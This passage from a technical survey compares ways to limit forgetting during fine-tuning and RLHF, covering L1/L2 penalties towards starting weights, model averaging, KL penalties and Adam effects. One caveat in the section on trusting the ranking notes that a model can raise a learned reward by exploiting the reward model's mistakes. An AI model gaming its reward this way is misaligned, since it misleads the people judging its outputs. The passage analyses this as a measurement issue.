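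An explicit penalty therefore adds to the limit that a short run already places on how far the weights move. If the short run has the same effect as a penalty with λ = 0.1, adding an explicit penalty with λ = 0.001 will hardly change the outcome. A test on a short run may then make the penalty look useless when it would matter in a longer one. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) also finds that early stopping no longer helps once the explicit penalty reaches a certain strength.

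### What regression theory adds

In the parabola model the starting weights are simply given. In practice they come from training on limited, noisy data, and some of that noise is built into θ₀. Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training Is Transfer-Suboptimal*, studied L2-SP for two linear regressions, a source task with true weights w₀ and a target task with true weights w₁. Both have fewer examples than features. The weights learned on the source task become θ₀, and the solution for the target task is

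θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ (Xᵀy + λθ₀)

where X holds the target task's inputs, one row per example, and y the correct outputs. This is the matrix form of the L2 solution above. Along directions in which the new data contain no information, θ stays at θ₀.

Hedges asked when this gives a lower error on the target task than the same penalty towards zero. For independent, equally scaled features and vanishingly small penalties on both tasks, the condition is

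2⟨w₀, w₁⟩ > ‖w₀‖² + σ₀² · p/(p − n₀ − 1)

Here ⟨w₀, w₁⟩ is the inner product of the two weight vectors, p is the number of features, n₀ is the number of source examples and σ₀² is the variance of the noise in the source outputs. Without noise, the condition requires w₁ to be closer to w₀ than to zero. Noise raises the minimum inner product, for example from 0.5 to 0.6 with 1,000 features, 499 source examples, ‖w₀‖² = 1 and σ₀² = 0.1.

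The condition does not depend on the number of target examples or on how noisy they are. In this setting, if the source weights are a better reference than zero with 10 target examples, they are still better with 1,000, though the difference is smaller.

Hedges also argues that the weight decay that gives the best source model is almost never the best for transfer to a new task. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network learned five animal classes and then four kinds of vehicle plus horses. With clean labels, the first task went best with no weight decay, but the second went best when the first stage had used a strength of 0.005. When Hedges flipped 40 per cent of the source labels, the best first-stage strength was higher for the source task (0.005) than for transfer (0.001). These results are averages over only three runs. The fine-tuning used ordinary weight decay,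 so the experiment did not test L2-SP.

The formulas that predict this reversal describe the limit of very large problems, and they disagree with the finite-sample condition. As the source penalty goes to zero, their noise term becomes σ₀²√(p/n₀). With twice as many features as examples, the multiplier on σ₀² is therefore about 1.4 in the formulas but 2 in the finite-sample condition, which is the safer result. All of these results concern error on the new task and don't measure what the model forgets.

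Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) include forgetting in their theory in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*. They study a model that learns T regression tasks in a row, each time with an L2 penalty towards the weights it had after the previous task, and they measure its average error over all the tasks so far. When the true weights of the tasks vary at random around a common average, the best fixed λ grows in proportion to T/ln T, so 100 tasks need a λ about five times as large as 10 tasks do. If λ is too small, the last few tasks dominate the final weights. They found similar behaviour in a small neural network trained on handwritten digits, and they suggest tuning λ on a few tasks and then scaling it up.

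### The penalty under Adam

Most language-model training uses a version of Adam, which divides the step for each weight by s_i, the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. There are two ways to add an L2 penalty. The coupled form puts it in the loss:

θ_i ← θ_i − η (g_i + λδ_i) / s_i

The decoupled form applies the pull after the division:

θ_i ← θ_i − η g_i / s_i − ηλδ_i

The coupled and decoupled forms are identical under plain gradient descent, which has no s_i. Under Adam, they pull weights back at different speeds and lead to different final weights. If two weights have each moved by 0.01, one with s_i = 0.1 and the other with s_i = 0.001, the coupled form pulls the second back 100 times as fast as the first, while the decoupled form pulls both back at the same rate. RecAdam uses the decoupled form for this reason.

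If training runs long enough to converge, however, only the coupled form matches the closed-form solution. It converges where g_i + λδ_i = 0, whatever s_i is. The decoupled form converges roughly where g_i + λs_iδ_i = 0, as if the penalty had strength λs_i. It therefore holds back weights with large gradients on the new task more than others. Those gradients don't directly measure anything about the old task, so this effect can't replace importance weights like those in EWC.

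The decoupled pull is also slow at common settings. Acting alone, it removes a fraction ηλ of a weight's remaining change at each step, so it takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to undo about two thirds of the change. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, that is a million steps, and a run of 1,000 steps would undo only 0.1 per cent. Undoing about two thirds in 1,000 steps would require a λ of around 100.

*Forget About It* (2025) averages the current weights with θ₀ at intervals during training, which has much the same effect as the decoupled pull but in larger jumps. Each averaging step multiplies δ by α, and k steps of the decoupled pull multiply it by (1 − ηλ)^k.

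L1 has another problem under Adam. If a weight gets almost no gradient from the task, nearly all its gradient comes from the penalty and has size λ. Adam divides by that size, so the step is about η regardless of λ, and the weight jitters around its starting value without settling on it. A decoupled version of L1 can return weights exactly to their starting values. It takes the task step first, then moves each weight towards its starting value by ηλ, stopping there if the weight reaches it.

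### Memory and rounding

The stored copy of θ₀ takes 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each. Full-precision training with Adam typically uses around 16 bytes per weight to store the weights, gradients and running averages, so the copy adds about an eighth to that memory. RLHF runs with a KL penalty already keep the starting model in memory to compute its probabilities, and the weight penalty can use the same copy if the hardware stores it somewhere the penalty computation can access. The weight penalty also doesn't need the extra pass through the starting model that a KL penalty requires. EWC needs a second list as long as θ₀ for its importance weights, and Karpel and colleagues cite not needing this list as an advantage of plain L2.

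Rounding can eliminate the penalty's effect. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, stores about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than half of that leaves the stored weight unchanged. If a weight has moved by 0.001, the decoupled pull with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1 is 10⁻⁹, about 60,000 times too small to change the stored value. The usual remedy is to keep the trained weights in 32 bits and round them only for the forward and backward passes. The copy of θ₀ can stay in 16 bits if the starting model came in that format, because training never updates it.

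Rounding can also leave weights exactly at their starting values, as an L1 penalty does. When a developer saves a fine-tuned model in bfloat16, any weight that moved by less than about half the spacing between adjacent bfloat16 values returns to its old value. A count of unchanged weights in the saved file then includes weights that training moved slightly.

### Decay towards zero during fine-tuning

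Training software usually offers weight decay as a standard setting, and it is easy to mistake for a penalty that protects old abilities. In the parabola model, decay adds (λ/2)(θ₀,i + δ_i)² for each weight, and the solution becomes

δ_i = (h_i d_i − λθ₀,i) / (h_i + λ)

For a weight that the new task does not use, h_i = 0. Weight decay then gives δ_i = −θ₀,i, shrinking the weight to zero, while a penalty towards θ₀ leaves it at its starting value.

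In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared decoupled L1 and L2 penalties under Adam. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the other three, but its internal representations of them stayed correct for far longer and were lost only after the weights had slowly drifted.

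The parabola model leaves out the cause of this drift. Adam takes steps of about the same size even when the gradient is small, so noise from the choice of training examples keeps moving the weights after the new task is learned. The distance from θ₀ grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps. A pull towards θ₀ stopped that growth, and a strong enough pull preserved the representations for the whole run. The weakest pull only delayed their disappearance. Weight decay had the opposite effect. When it was strong enough to act before the noise did, the representations disappeared after about 1/(ηλ) steps.

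Even the strongest penalty towards θ₀ did not restore the dropped expansions to the model's output, although it kept the information in the network. Luo and colleagues found that the change in behaviour required only a small shift in the weights, which the new task's gradient maintained against the penalty.

A second test of decay towards zero comes from Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their networks take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. They trained one network on a picture of a butterfly, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on one region of the picture, first towards a version that looked more like a fly and then back. They measured forgetting as the error in the rest of the picture, which the fine-tuning never included.

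Adding λ‖θ‖² during fine-tuning increased forgetting. Lehman and Stanley tried strengths from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ at several learning rates, with three runs per setting and ten for the best settings. At 10⁻⁴ the network could no longer learn the new versions at any learning rate. They think forgetting probably increased because the easiest way to shrink the weights is to spoil the part of the picture that the loss doesn't cover. Weight decay during the first stage of training made no significant difference, with an error of 0.040 at the best setting and 0.046 without decay (p = 0.33). They did not test a penalty towards θ₀, and they note that decay during fine-tuning in a sense acts in the opposite direction to EWC.

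## Reward gained against ability kept: the penalties and their rivals

Lin and colleagues tested L1 and L2 penalties towards the starting weights in RLHF, using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model with about 3 billion weights. Each strength of a penalty gives one trained model, and they plot every model as a point on a graph. The horizontal axis is the average reward of its responses, according to a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The vertical axis is a benchmark score, with a separate graph for each of three groups of benchmarks:

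| Graph | Benchmarks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (school science), RACE (passages from English exams), PIQA (everyday physics) | accuracy |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD, DROP | F1 |
| Translation | WMT 2014, French to English | BLEU |

A model with a reward of 6.6 and a reading score of 16 is better on both axes than one with 6.5 and 15. A model with 6.9 and 13 is neither better nor worse overall than the other two, because its reward is higher but its reading score is lower. The Pareto front consists of the models that no other model beats on both axes.

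Under the formula used to train the reward model, a person has a 55 per cent chance of preferring a response that scores 0.2 higher than another, and a 73 per cent chance of preferring one that scores 1 higher.

### How the tax grows during training

Without any remedy, reward and forgetting increased together. During rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the average reward of OpenLLaMA-3B rose from about 5 to about 6.75, while its translation score fell from about 30 to about 5 and its reading score from about 17 to about 11. (These figures are read from graphs.) Its common-sense score rose at first and then fell, staying between roughly 53.8 and 54.8 per cent. The early rise means θ₀ did not give the best common-sense score, so a penalty strong enough to hold the model there would have prevented this small gain as well as the gain in reward.

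Longer answers may explain part of the fall in reading comprehension, as with InstructGPT's early fall on DROP. F1 combines precision, the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. If a 30-word response includes all three words of a reference answer, precision is 10 per cent, recall is 100 per cent and F1 is about 18 per cent. With a 50-word response, F1 falls to about 11 per cent. A model's score could therefore fall this much just because its answers get longer, which is a common effect of RLHF. BLEU also drops when a model adds remarks to a translation. Scores hardly moved on the common-sense tests, which are multiple choice, so length should matter much less there. Part of the tax in these graphs may therefore be a change of style, which Lin and colleagues do not measure separately.

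### What the L1 and L2 penalties achieved

Both penalties reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. Lin and colleagues tried five strengths of each and show the results only as points on the three graphs. In the text, they don't rank L1 against L2 or quantify the trade-off, for example as reward lost per point of BLEU kept. Their main finding is that model averaging, which mixes the weights from before and after RLHF, had a better Pareto front than nearly all the other methods, though they don't name the exception.

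In the two-weight example, the plain penalties did worse than averaging when the old ability depended mainly on the weight that also mattered most for the new task. If the same holds for a language model, the result suggests that the reward and the old abilities depended largely on the same weights.

Averaging also takes much less compute to tune. After one RLHF run, a developer can try any number of mixes without further training, whereas each new penalty strength needs a separate run. The penalty curves therefore have only five points each, spanning a factor of 10 in strength for L2 and 25 for L1, so the study could have missed the range in which a penalty does best.

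### The other rivals

The comparison included several other ways of limiting what the model forgets:

| Method | What it does | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | keeps the model from an earlier round | rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 |
| LoRA | restricts the update to matrices of low rank | ranks 16 to 512 |
| Knowledge distillation | penalises changes in the output probabilities | strengths 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ |
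| Model averaging | uses (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ | α from 0 to 1 |
| Experience replay | adds pretraining text to the training data | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the RLHF data |
| KL penalty, with PPO | lowers the reward when the outputs change | coefficients 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

Early stopping is the method most similar to the L2 penalty. The two have similar effects on a quadratic loss, so their curves should lie fairly close together if the analogy holds for a language model. Without printed values, it is hard to say whether they did.

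LoRA (low-rank adaptation) writes the change to each weight matrix as a product BA of two thin matrices and trains only those. For a 3,200 × 3,200 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 10.2 million numbers. LoRA trains 102,400 at rank 16, or 1 per cent as many, and 32 per cent as many at rank 512. It restricts the form of the update but not its size, so the model can still move a long way from θ₀. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, the choice of layers mattered at least as much as the rank. When they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, only rank 512 gave a reasonable reward. When they also applied it to the attention blocks, which combine information across tokens, rank 16 was enough.

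Knowledge distillation adds a charge on outputs to the loss:

λ ‖π_θ(x) − π_θ₀(x)‖²

This penalty is the squared difference between the probabilities that the current and starting models assign. Like a KL penalty, it covers only the text used in training. The three strengths span a factor of 10,000, leaving large gaps between the points.

Unlike the other methods, replay requires access to the pretraining data. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA partly because its data are public. They drew random samples from that data and set the strength of replay by how much they added. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation.

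They attribute this to how little of the pretraining data replay covered. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens and the pretraining data to 1.2 trillion, so even a replay set four times the size of the RLHF data covered about 0.13 per cent of the pretraining text. (They put the share at 0.03 per cent, which matches a replay set the same size as the RLHF data.) A small random sample may contain hardly any French alongside its English translation. That would explain the translation result, though they did not test this by adding more such text. A developer who knows which ability is at risk could choose replay text to protect it, but this comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

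For the KL penalty, Lin and colleagues switched to PPO and replaced the reward r by

r − η ln( π_θ(y | x) / π_θ₀(y | x) )

With η = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as probable as it was under the starting model has about 0.46 subtracted from its reward. Raising η reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and forgetting. The plot of this comparison covers only reading comprehension.

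KL coefficients below 0.05 were unusable because the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward. Collapsing models typically refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence. The averaged PPO model therefore probably had a KL penalty during training too. If so, the experiment compared adding averaging to a KL penalty with making the KL penalty stronger. This comparison is useful for a developer, but it doesn't show that averaging can replace the KL penalty, which also kept training stable.

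### Why averaging might work so well

Lin and colleagues use a simple model of classification to explain why averaging works. Two classifiers each rely on n features of the input and share n_o of them. Each feature has probability p of pointing to a random class instead of the correct one. A classifier adds up the evidence from its features, so it does better with more features, whose failures can cancel out.

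If both classifiers have the same set of classes, the accuracy of each one alone is F((1 − p)√n), where F is a function that increases with its argument. Averaging their weights and features gives

F( (1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o) )

This equals the accuracy of a single classifier with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. Suppose each classifier uses n = 20 features and they share n_o = 5. The average is then as accurate as one classifier with 32 features. (It actually uses 35 different features, but the shared ones count double, so accuracy drops more when they fail.) If the classifiers use the same features, n_o = n and averaging doesn't improve accuracy.

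If instead the tasks have no classes in common, averaging also gains nothing, because the features that one classifier has learned carry no information about the other's classes. The formal result is that averaging helps more when the tasks are similar than when they aren't, and that this difference shrinks as the overlap in features grows.

To apply this to RLHF, Lin and colleagues treat θ₀ as the model for the old abilities and θ as the model for the reward. They argue that the early layers of a language model, which represent features such as word meanings, serve both tasks, so averaging should help most there.

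The proof covers a single-layer classifier, while a language model has many layers and generates text. It also assumes equally strong features that don't interfere with one another, little noise, and a half-and-half mix. Under these assumptions, averaging never makes either task worse. In the experiments, however, moving along the averaging curve usually meant losing some reward to regain some ability, so the proposition can't explain the trade-off. RLHF also starts from θ₀, so the two models probably share most of their features, in which case the formula predicts only a small gain.

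The proposition also does not cover L1 or L2 penalties. It gives a reason an average might be better than expected, but not a reason a penalised model should be worse than an average.

### Averaging some layers more than others

Lin and colleagues then tested the idea about early layers more directly. They divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26), then averaged one part at a time and left the other two at their RLHF values. Averaging the input part raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, and did the same for models trained with DPO and PPO. This fits their explanation, but there are other possible explanations; for example, RLHF might have changed the early layers in ways that were simply noise.

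They then built a method called heterogeneous model averaging, which chooses a separate α for each part. It works as follows:

1. Train the model with RLHF as usual, then have it generate responses to the training prompts.
2. Take about 2,000 responses from among the 5,000 with the highest rewards.
3. Hold the mean of the three α values fixed, and adjust them so that the mixed model gives those responses the highest possible probability.

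Only three numbers are trained, and no step uses the benchmarks. The method gave a better trade-off than plain averaging under each RLHF algorithm. Dividing the layers into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension, probably because training more numbers allows a closer fit to the reward.

Choosing the mix on a benchmark can go wrong in a similar way. AdaMerging, an existing method that sets a ratio for every layer, produced mixed models that did poorly on common sense when it was given labelled reading-comprehension data. The same could happen with a penalty strength chosen on a single benchmark.

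A test on larger models used two public models with around 7 billion weights each. Zephyr-7B-β is an instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B that was further trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on Google's Gemma-7B. GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses to a set of instructions with GPT-4's own.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | β with layer-wise averaging | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Gemma with layer-wise averaging |
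|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, most only slightly. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly one point. The results are good evidence that averaging did not greatly harm the responses, but much weaker evidence that it improved them. The benchmark gains of 0.6 to 1.5 points in reading and translation came with essentially no loss in win rate. The test did not include any model trained with an L1 or L2 penalty.

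### Which way the recommended 0.2 runs

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 to reduce the tax without hurting the reward. Under their formula, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, the mix would be 80 per cent starting weights and 20 per cent RLHF weights, but their results suggest the reverse.

On OpenLLaMA-3B, reward along the full averaging curve ranges from about 5 to about 7. The mixes labelled 0.2 to 0.4, including variants with 0.1 less in some layers, all have rewards between about 6.6 and 7.0. Rewards this close to the top would be surprising if the mixes were mostly starting weights. The Zephyr results also suggest that a low label means mostly aligned weights. The model labelled 0.2 had a higher win rate than the aligned model, and its reading score of 38.93 is much closer to the aligned model's 37.47 than to the highest reading score on the averaging curve, about 42.

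The layer-wise experiments also suggest that α is the share of starting weights. The diagram of the method shows the largest share of starting weights in the input part, at 70 per cent, with 30 per cent in the output part. In the patterns tested by hand, α is largest in the input part too.

The recommended mix is therefore most likely 0.2θ₀ + 0.8θ, or α = 0.8 in the printed formula. This is an inference, since a reward that rises very steeply near θ₀ could produce a similar graph. A developer can easily settle the question by evaluating both mixes. Reversing the two weights by mistake would discard most of the RLHF update.

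### How far to trust the ranking

The penalised and averaged models were trained differently. Averaging used the model from the full RLHF run, which had generated fresh responses in every round. For the penalties, Lin and colleagues collected the best responses from such a run and fine-tuned θ₀ on them with the penalty added. Learning from a fixed collection may by itself give a lower reward than learning round by round. The penalty strengths they list don't include zero, so the reward lost to the penalty can't be separated from the reward lost to the change in procedure.

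The reward measure is also a problem. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects responses by their reward, and the horizontal axis of the graphs is also a learned reward. A model can raise such a score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, without producing responses that a person would find better. If the unpenalised run did this, part of the reward lost under the penalties did not reflect better responses, and the graphs overstate the loss. The same correction would also favour averaging, so its effect on the ranking is unclear. The Zephyr test used outside judges but included only averaged models.

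The differences on common sense are small enough for chance to matter. The axis covers only about 1.4 percentage points from its lowest label to its highest, and an accuracy of 54.5 per cent on 6,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the error, but ranking methods a few tenths of a point apart would still require repeated runs. Translation scores change much more, so they are a firmer basis for a ranking, if one accepts BLEU as a measure of what the model can still do.

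The tests of L1 and L2 also used only one small model and one RLHF algorithm, which was neither DPO nor PPO. The results could differ with either. Lin and colleagues found that models trained with DPO lost less ability but also reached a lower reward, so a penalty would have less forgetting to prevent. They add that comparing DPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on reward is unfair, because DPO doesn't optimise the reward directly. PPO's KL penalty already limits how far the model can move, so adding an L2 penalty might do little.

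The study also didn't try combining a penalty with averaging. A developer could train with a weak penalty and then average the result with θ₀. In the parabola model, the penalty would shrink the changes to low-curvature weights, and averaging would then shrink all changes by the same factor. Whether the combination beats either method alone would depend on which weights the old abilities use.

### Resetting and merging during training

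Other researchers have moved the averaging into the training run. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a running average of the weights alongside the model. At every training step the average moves a little towards the current weights:

θ_avg ← β θ_avg + (1 − β) θ

The method periodically replaces the model's weights with their exponential moving average, then resets the average to the starting weights, θ₀. After n steps, θ₀ still makes up a share βⁿ of the average, or 37 per cent when β = 0.99 and n = 100. Each reset therefore pulls the model part of the way back to θ₀ without adding a term to the loss, and the model then recovers its reward quickly.

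Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Elastic Reset earns more reward with less drift than rival methods, including the usual KL penalty, on a small translation task and a task of writing positive film reviews. They also used it to train a technical question-answering chatbot from LLaMA-7B, which they found more capable and better aligned. An L2 penalty pulls the model back at every step with a force proportional to its distance from the starting weights, while Elastic Reset lets the model move freely and then pulls it back in one jump. The jump also averages out some of the noise in recent steps, which a penalty doesn't do directly.

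Lin and colleagues included a moving-average method in their comparison, citing Elastic Reset as its source, and found that plain averaging did better. They call the method stochastic moving averaging and don't give its settings. Their version may have left out the resets, so the result is not a clear test of Elastic Reset.

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) also starts from the observation that plain averaging recovers basic abilities but lowers reward. Its optimiser instead merges at every step, combining each gradient with the difference between the instruction-tuned and pretrained weights, θ₀ − θ_pre, so that training raises the reward while tending to continue in the direction of instruction tuning. Unlike a penalty towards θ₀, which depends on how far the model has moved and resists every direction equally, the merging step favours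 one direction and doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

*Online Merging Optimizers* tested its optimiser on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion weights, trained with DPO and with KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The optimiser gave higher rewards and a lower tax than its rivals, which included LoRA, a moving average and several ways of merging after training. None of the methods listed in the results is an L1 or L2 penalty.

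More recently, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged weights from before and after alignment and found mixes that were more accurate than either parent. The same mixes recovered much of the calibration lost in alignment, so the models' confidence matched their accuracy better. This agrees with the Zephyr results, where a mixed model also beat the aligned one on every measure. It suggests that the alignment tax includes lost calibration as well as lost benchmark points. Lin and colleagues did not test whether L1 or L2 penalties preserve calibration.

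*Model Soup for Better RLHF* argues that a KL penalty keeps training in a narrow region around the starting model and so prevents it from finding better solutions. It proposes averaging weights to avoid this. The argument would apply at least as much to a strong L2 penalty. Averaging after training lets the model explore without that limit first, and only then moves it back towards the starting weights.

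In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues worked on instruction tuning, the stage before RLHF. They split the data into portions, trained a separate model on each and merged the models. They suspected that biases in the data caused part of the tax, and separate models are unlikely to pick up all the same biases. This could protect abilities that a penalty in RLHF cannot, because instruction tuning damages them before RLHF starts from θ₀.

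No one seems to have replicated the L1 and L2 curves themselves. The finding that these penalties rank below model averaging in RLHF still comes from one comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B.

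## 2025–2026: is distance in weights the right thing to limit?

L1 and L2 penalties reduce forgetting only if a model that stays near its starting weights also keeps its old abilities. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 find that changes in a model's outputs predict forgetting better than changes in its weights. Others suggest that the location or direction of the weight changes matters more than their total size.

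### Predicting forgetting from outputs and from weights

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For the language models, they used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes the better ones more probable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on unrelated tasks, which for the language models were six benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming).

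With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while the old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lowered the old scores much more, especially in mathematics. On the chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning showed the same trade-off between new and old performance in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network to find out what predicts forgetting, because they needed far more runs than were practical with language models. They trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and checked how well it still recognised clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so networks with very different outputs could be equally accurate. For each measure of how much the network had changed, they fitted a quadratic curve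 to predict forgetting from that measure. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model relative to fine-tuned model (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model relative to starting model (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance in weights, with Fisher importance weights | 0.58 |
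| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| L2 distance in internal activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance in internal activations | 0.52 |
| L1 distance in weights | 0.34 |

L1 distance in weights came last. The Fisher-weighted distance, which EWC limits, did better but was still far behind KL divergence, even though it used inputs from the old task and KL divergence used only inputs from the new one. The table doesn't include plain L2 distance, so the experiment doesn't directly test the quantity that an L2 penalty limits.

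How the difference in outputs is measured also matters. The L2 distance between output distributions predicted forgetting no better than the Fisher-weighted distance in weights. Lin and colleagues used the squared L2 distance between outputs for knowledge distillation in their RLHF comparison, so their distillation results are weak evidence of how a KL penalty would have done.

The comparison covers both training methods, but a weight penalty is applied with the method and data fixed. It only has to make the model forget less than it would without the penalty. Distance in weights could therefore be a poor guide to forgetting across methods and still be useful within one.

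For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for KL divergence but give no figure for any distance in weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 0.96 as a result across several kinds of training, but that figure comes from the small digit network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would account for about 27 per cent of the variation. Its KL estimates came from only 100 examples, however, and noise may have weakened the correlation.

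### What on-policy training leaves for a penalty to do

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the current model. Suppose the starting model answers a question with A 60 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 20 per cent, and that A and B are both correct. Keeping only the correct samples gives 75 per cent A and 25 per cent B, which has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 from the starting model. A model that perfectly learns a supervised dataset that always gives B is also always correct, but it has changed much more, with a divergence of ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61.

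Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the filtered mix has the lowest divergence of any distribution that is always correct. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward also converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting one. (The proofs use reverse KL, while forward KL was the best predictor in the experiment. The conditions also don't hold exactly for neural networks.)

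They then checked whether the source of the data was really responsible, since GRPO also differs from supervised fine-tuning in learning from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions they added two methods:

| Method | Responses from the current model | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | yes | no | low |
| SimPO | no | yes | high |
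| Supervised fine-tuning | no | no | high |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the current model and fine-tunes it on the correct ones, which makes it rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a pass-or-fail filter. The result is therefore directly relevant to the RLHF experiments with L1 and L2 penalties, where Lin and colleagues trained the penalised models on saved responses from an earlier run rather than fresh samples.

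Training on samples reused in this way may cause little forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model by supervised fine-tuning on responses from a reinforcement-learning run, it matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. *Retaining by Doing* also found less forgetting with such data. A penalty tested on reused samples may therefore have less forgetting to prevent than it would on responses written by people or by an unrelated model, so the test could understate the penalty's value for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

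However, on-policy data didn't prevent all forgetting in RLHF. Lin and colleagues' unpenalised run lost most of its translation score. The type of reward may explain the difference. With a 0-or-1 reward, the pressure to change stops once every answer is correct, whereas a learned reward can keep rising. Choosing the best of four samples shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 4 − 3/4 ≈ 0.64 per round, but each round starts from the already shifted model, so this bound doesn't limit the total change. A penalty towards θ₀ can restrict that total.

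### Rare tokens in the output layer

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights responsible for forgetting in continued pretraining rather than RLHF. They trained existing models on 40 million tokens of new text, usually Korean, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time.

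Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings. Each token has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the model multiplies with its internal state h to score that token as a candidate for the next token. In five models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4 to 12.3 per cent.

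The cause is an interaction between the loss and Adam. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t, the gradient for its output embedding is

(p_t − 1) h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h otherwise

A token that never appears in the Korean text gets only the second kind of gradient. This gradient always pushes the token's score down, but it is so small that plain gradient descent would barely move the embedding. Adam, however, divides each weight's step by s, the typical size of its gradients, so a steady gradient of 0.00000005 produces nearly as large a step as one of 0.00001.

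Adam also adds a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸, to s, which multiplies the step by s/(s + ε). Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. A weight with s = 5 × 10⁻⁸ then keeps 0.05 per cent of its step, while one with s = 10⁻⁴ keeps half. This removed between 39.4 and 67.9 per cent of the forgetting in seven settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion weights. In an eighth setting, with a 160-million-weight model, training collapsed at the learning rate they would otherwise have used. The lower end of the range is somewhat optimistic. Most models were run three times, and when Han and colleagues ran the 410-million-weight model six times, the average reduction in forgetting fell from 43.8 to 32.7 per cent and the model learned 7 per cent less than without the change.

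Raising ε in the output layer would probably help less in RLHF. Forgetting was greatest when many tokens of the old text were rare in the new text, as with Korean. After instruction tuning on Alpaca, an English dataset, raising ε removed only 6 to 15 per cent of the forgetting, and most of the forgetting came from the body of the network. RLHF on mostly English prompts resembles the Alpaca case more than the Korean one. Translation from French to English, which got worse in the RLHF comparison, requires English output, so the output embeddings for French words are unlikely to be the main cause.

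### L2 and KL penalties side by side

Han and colleagues also tested an L2 penalty towards the starting weights and a KL penalty towards the starting model. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, averaged over three runs. Both columns are relative to a run without any remedy.

| Method | Forgetting removed (%) | Change in learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher ε in the output layer | 69.5 | +0.4 |
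| L2 penalty, λ = 10 | 11.2 | −1.3 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 30 | 29.3 | −4.4 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 100 | 64.3 | −15.4 |
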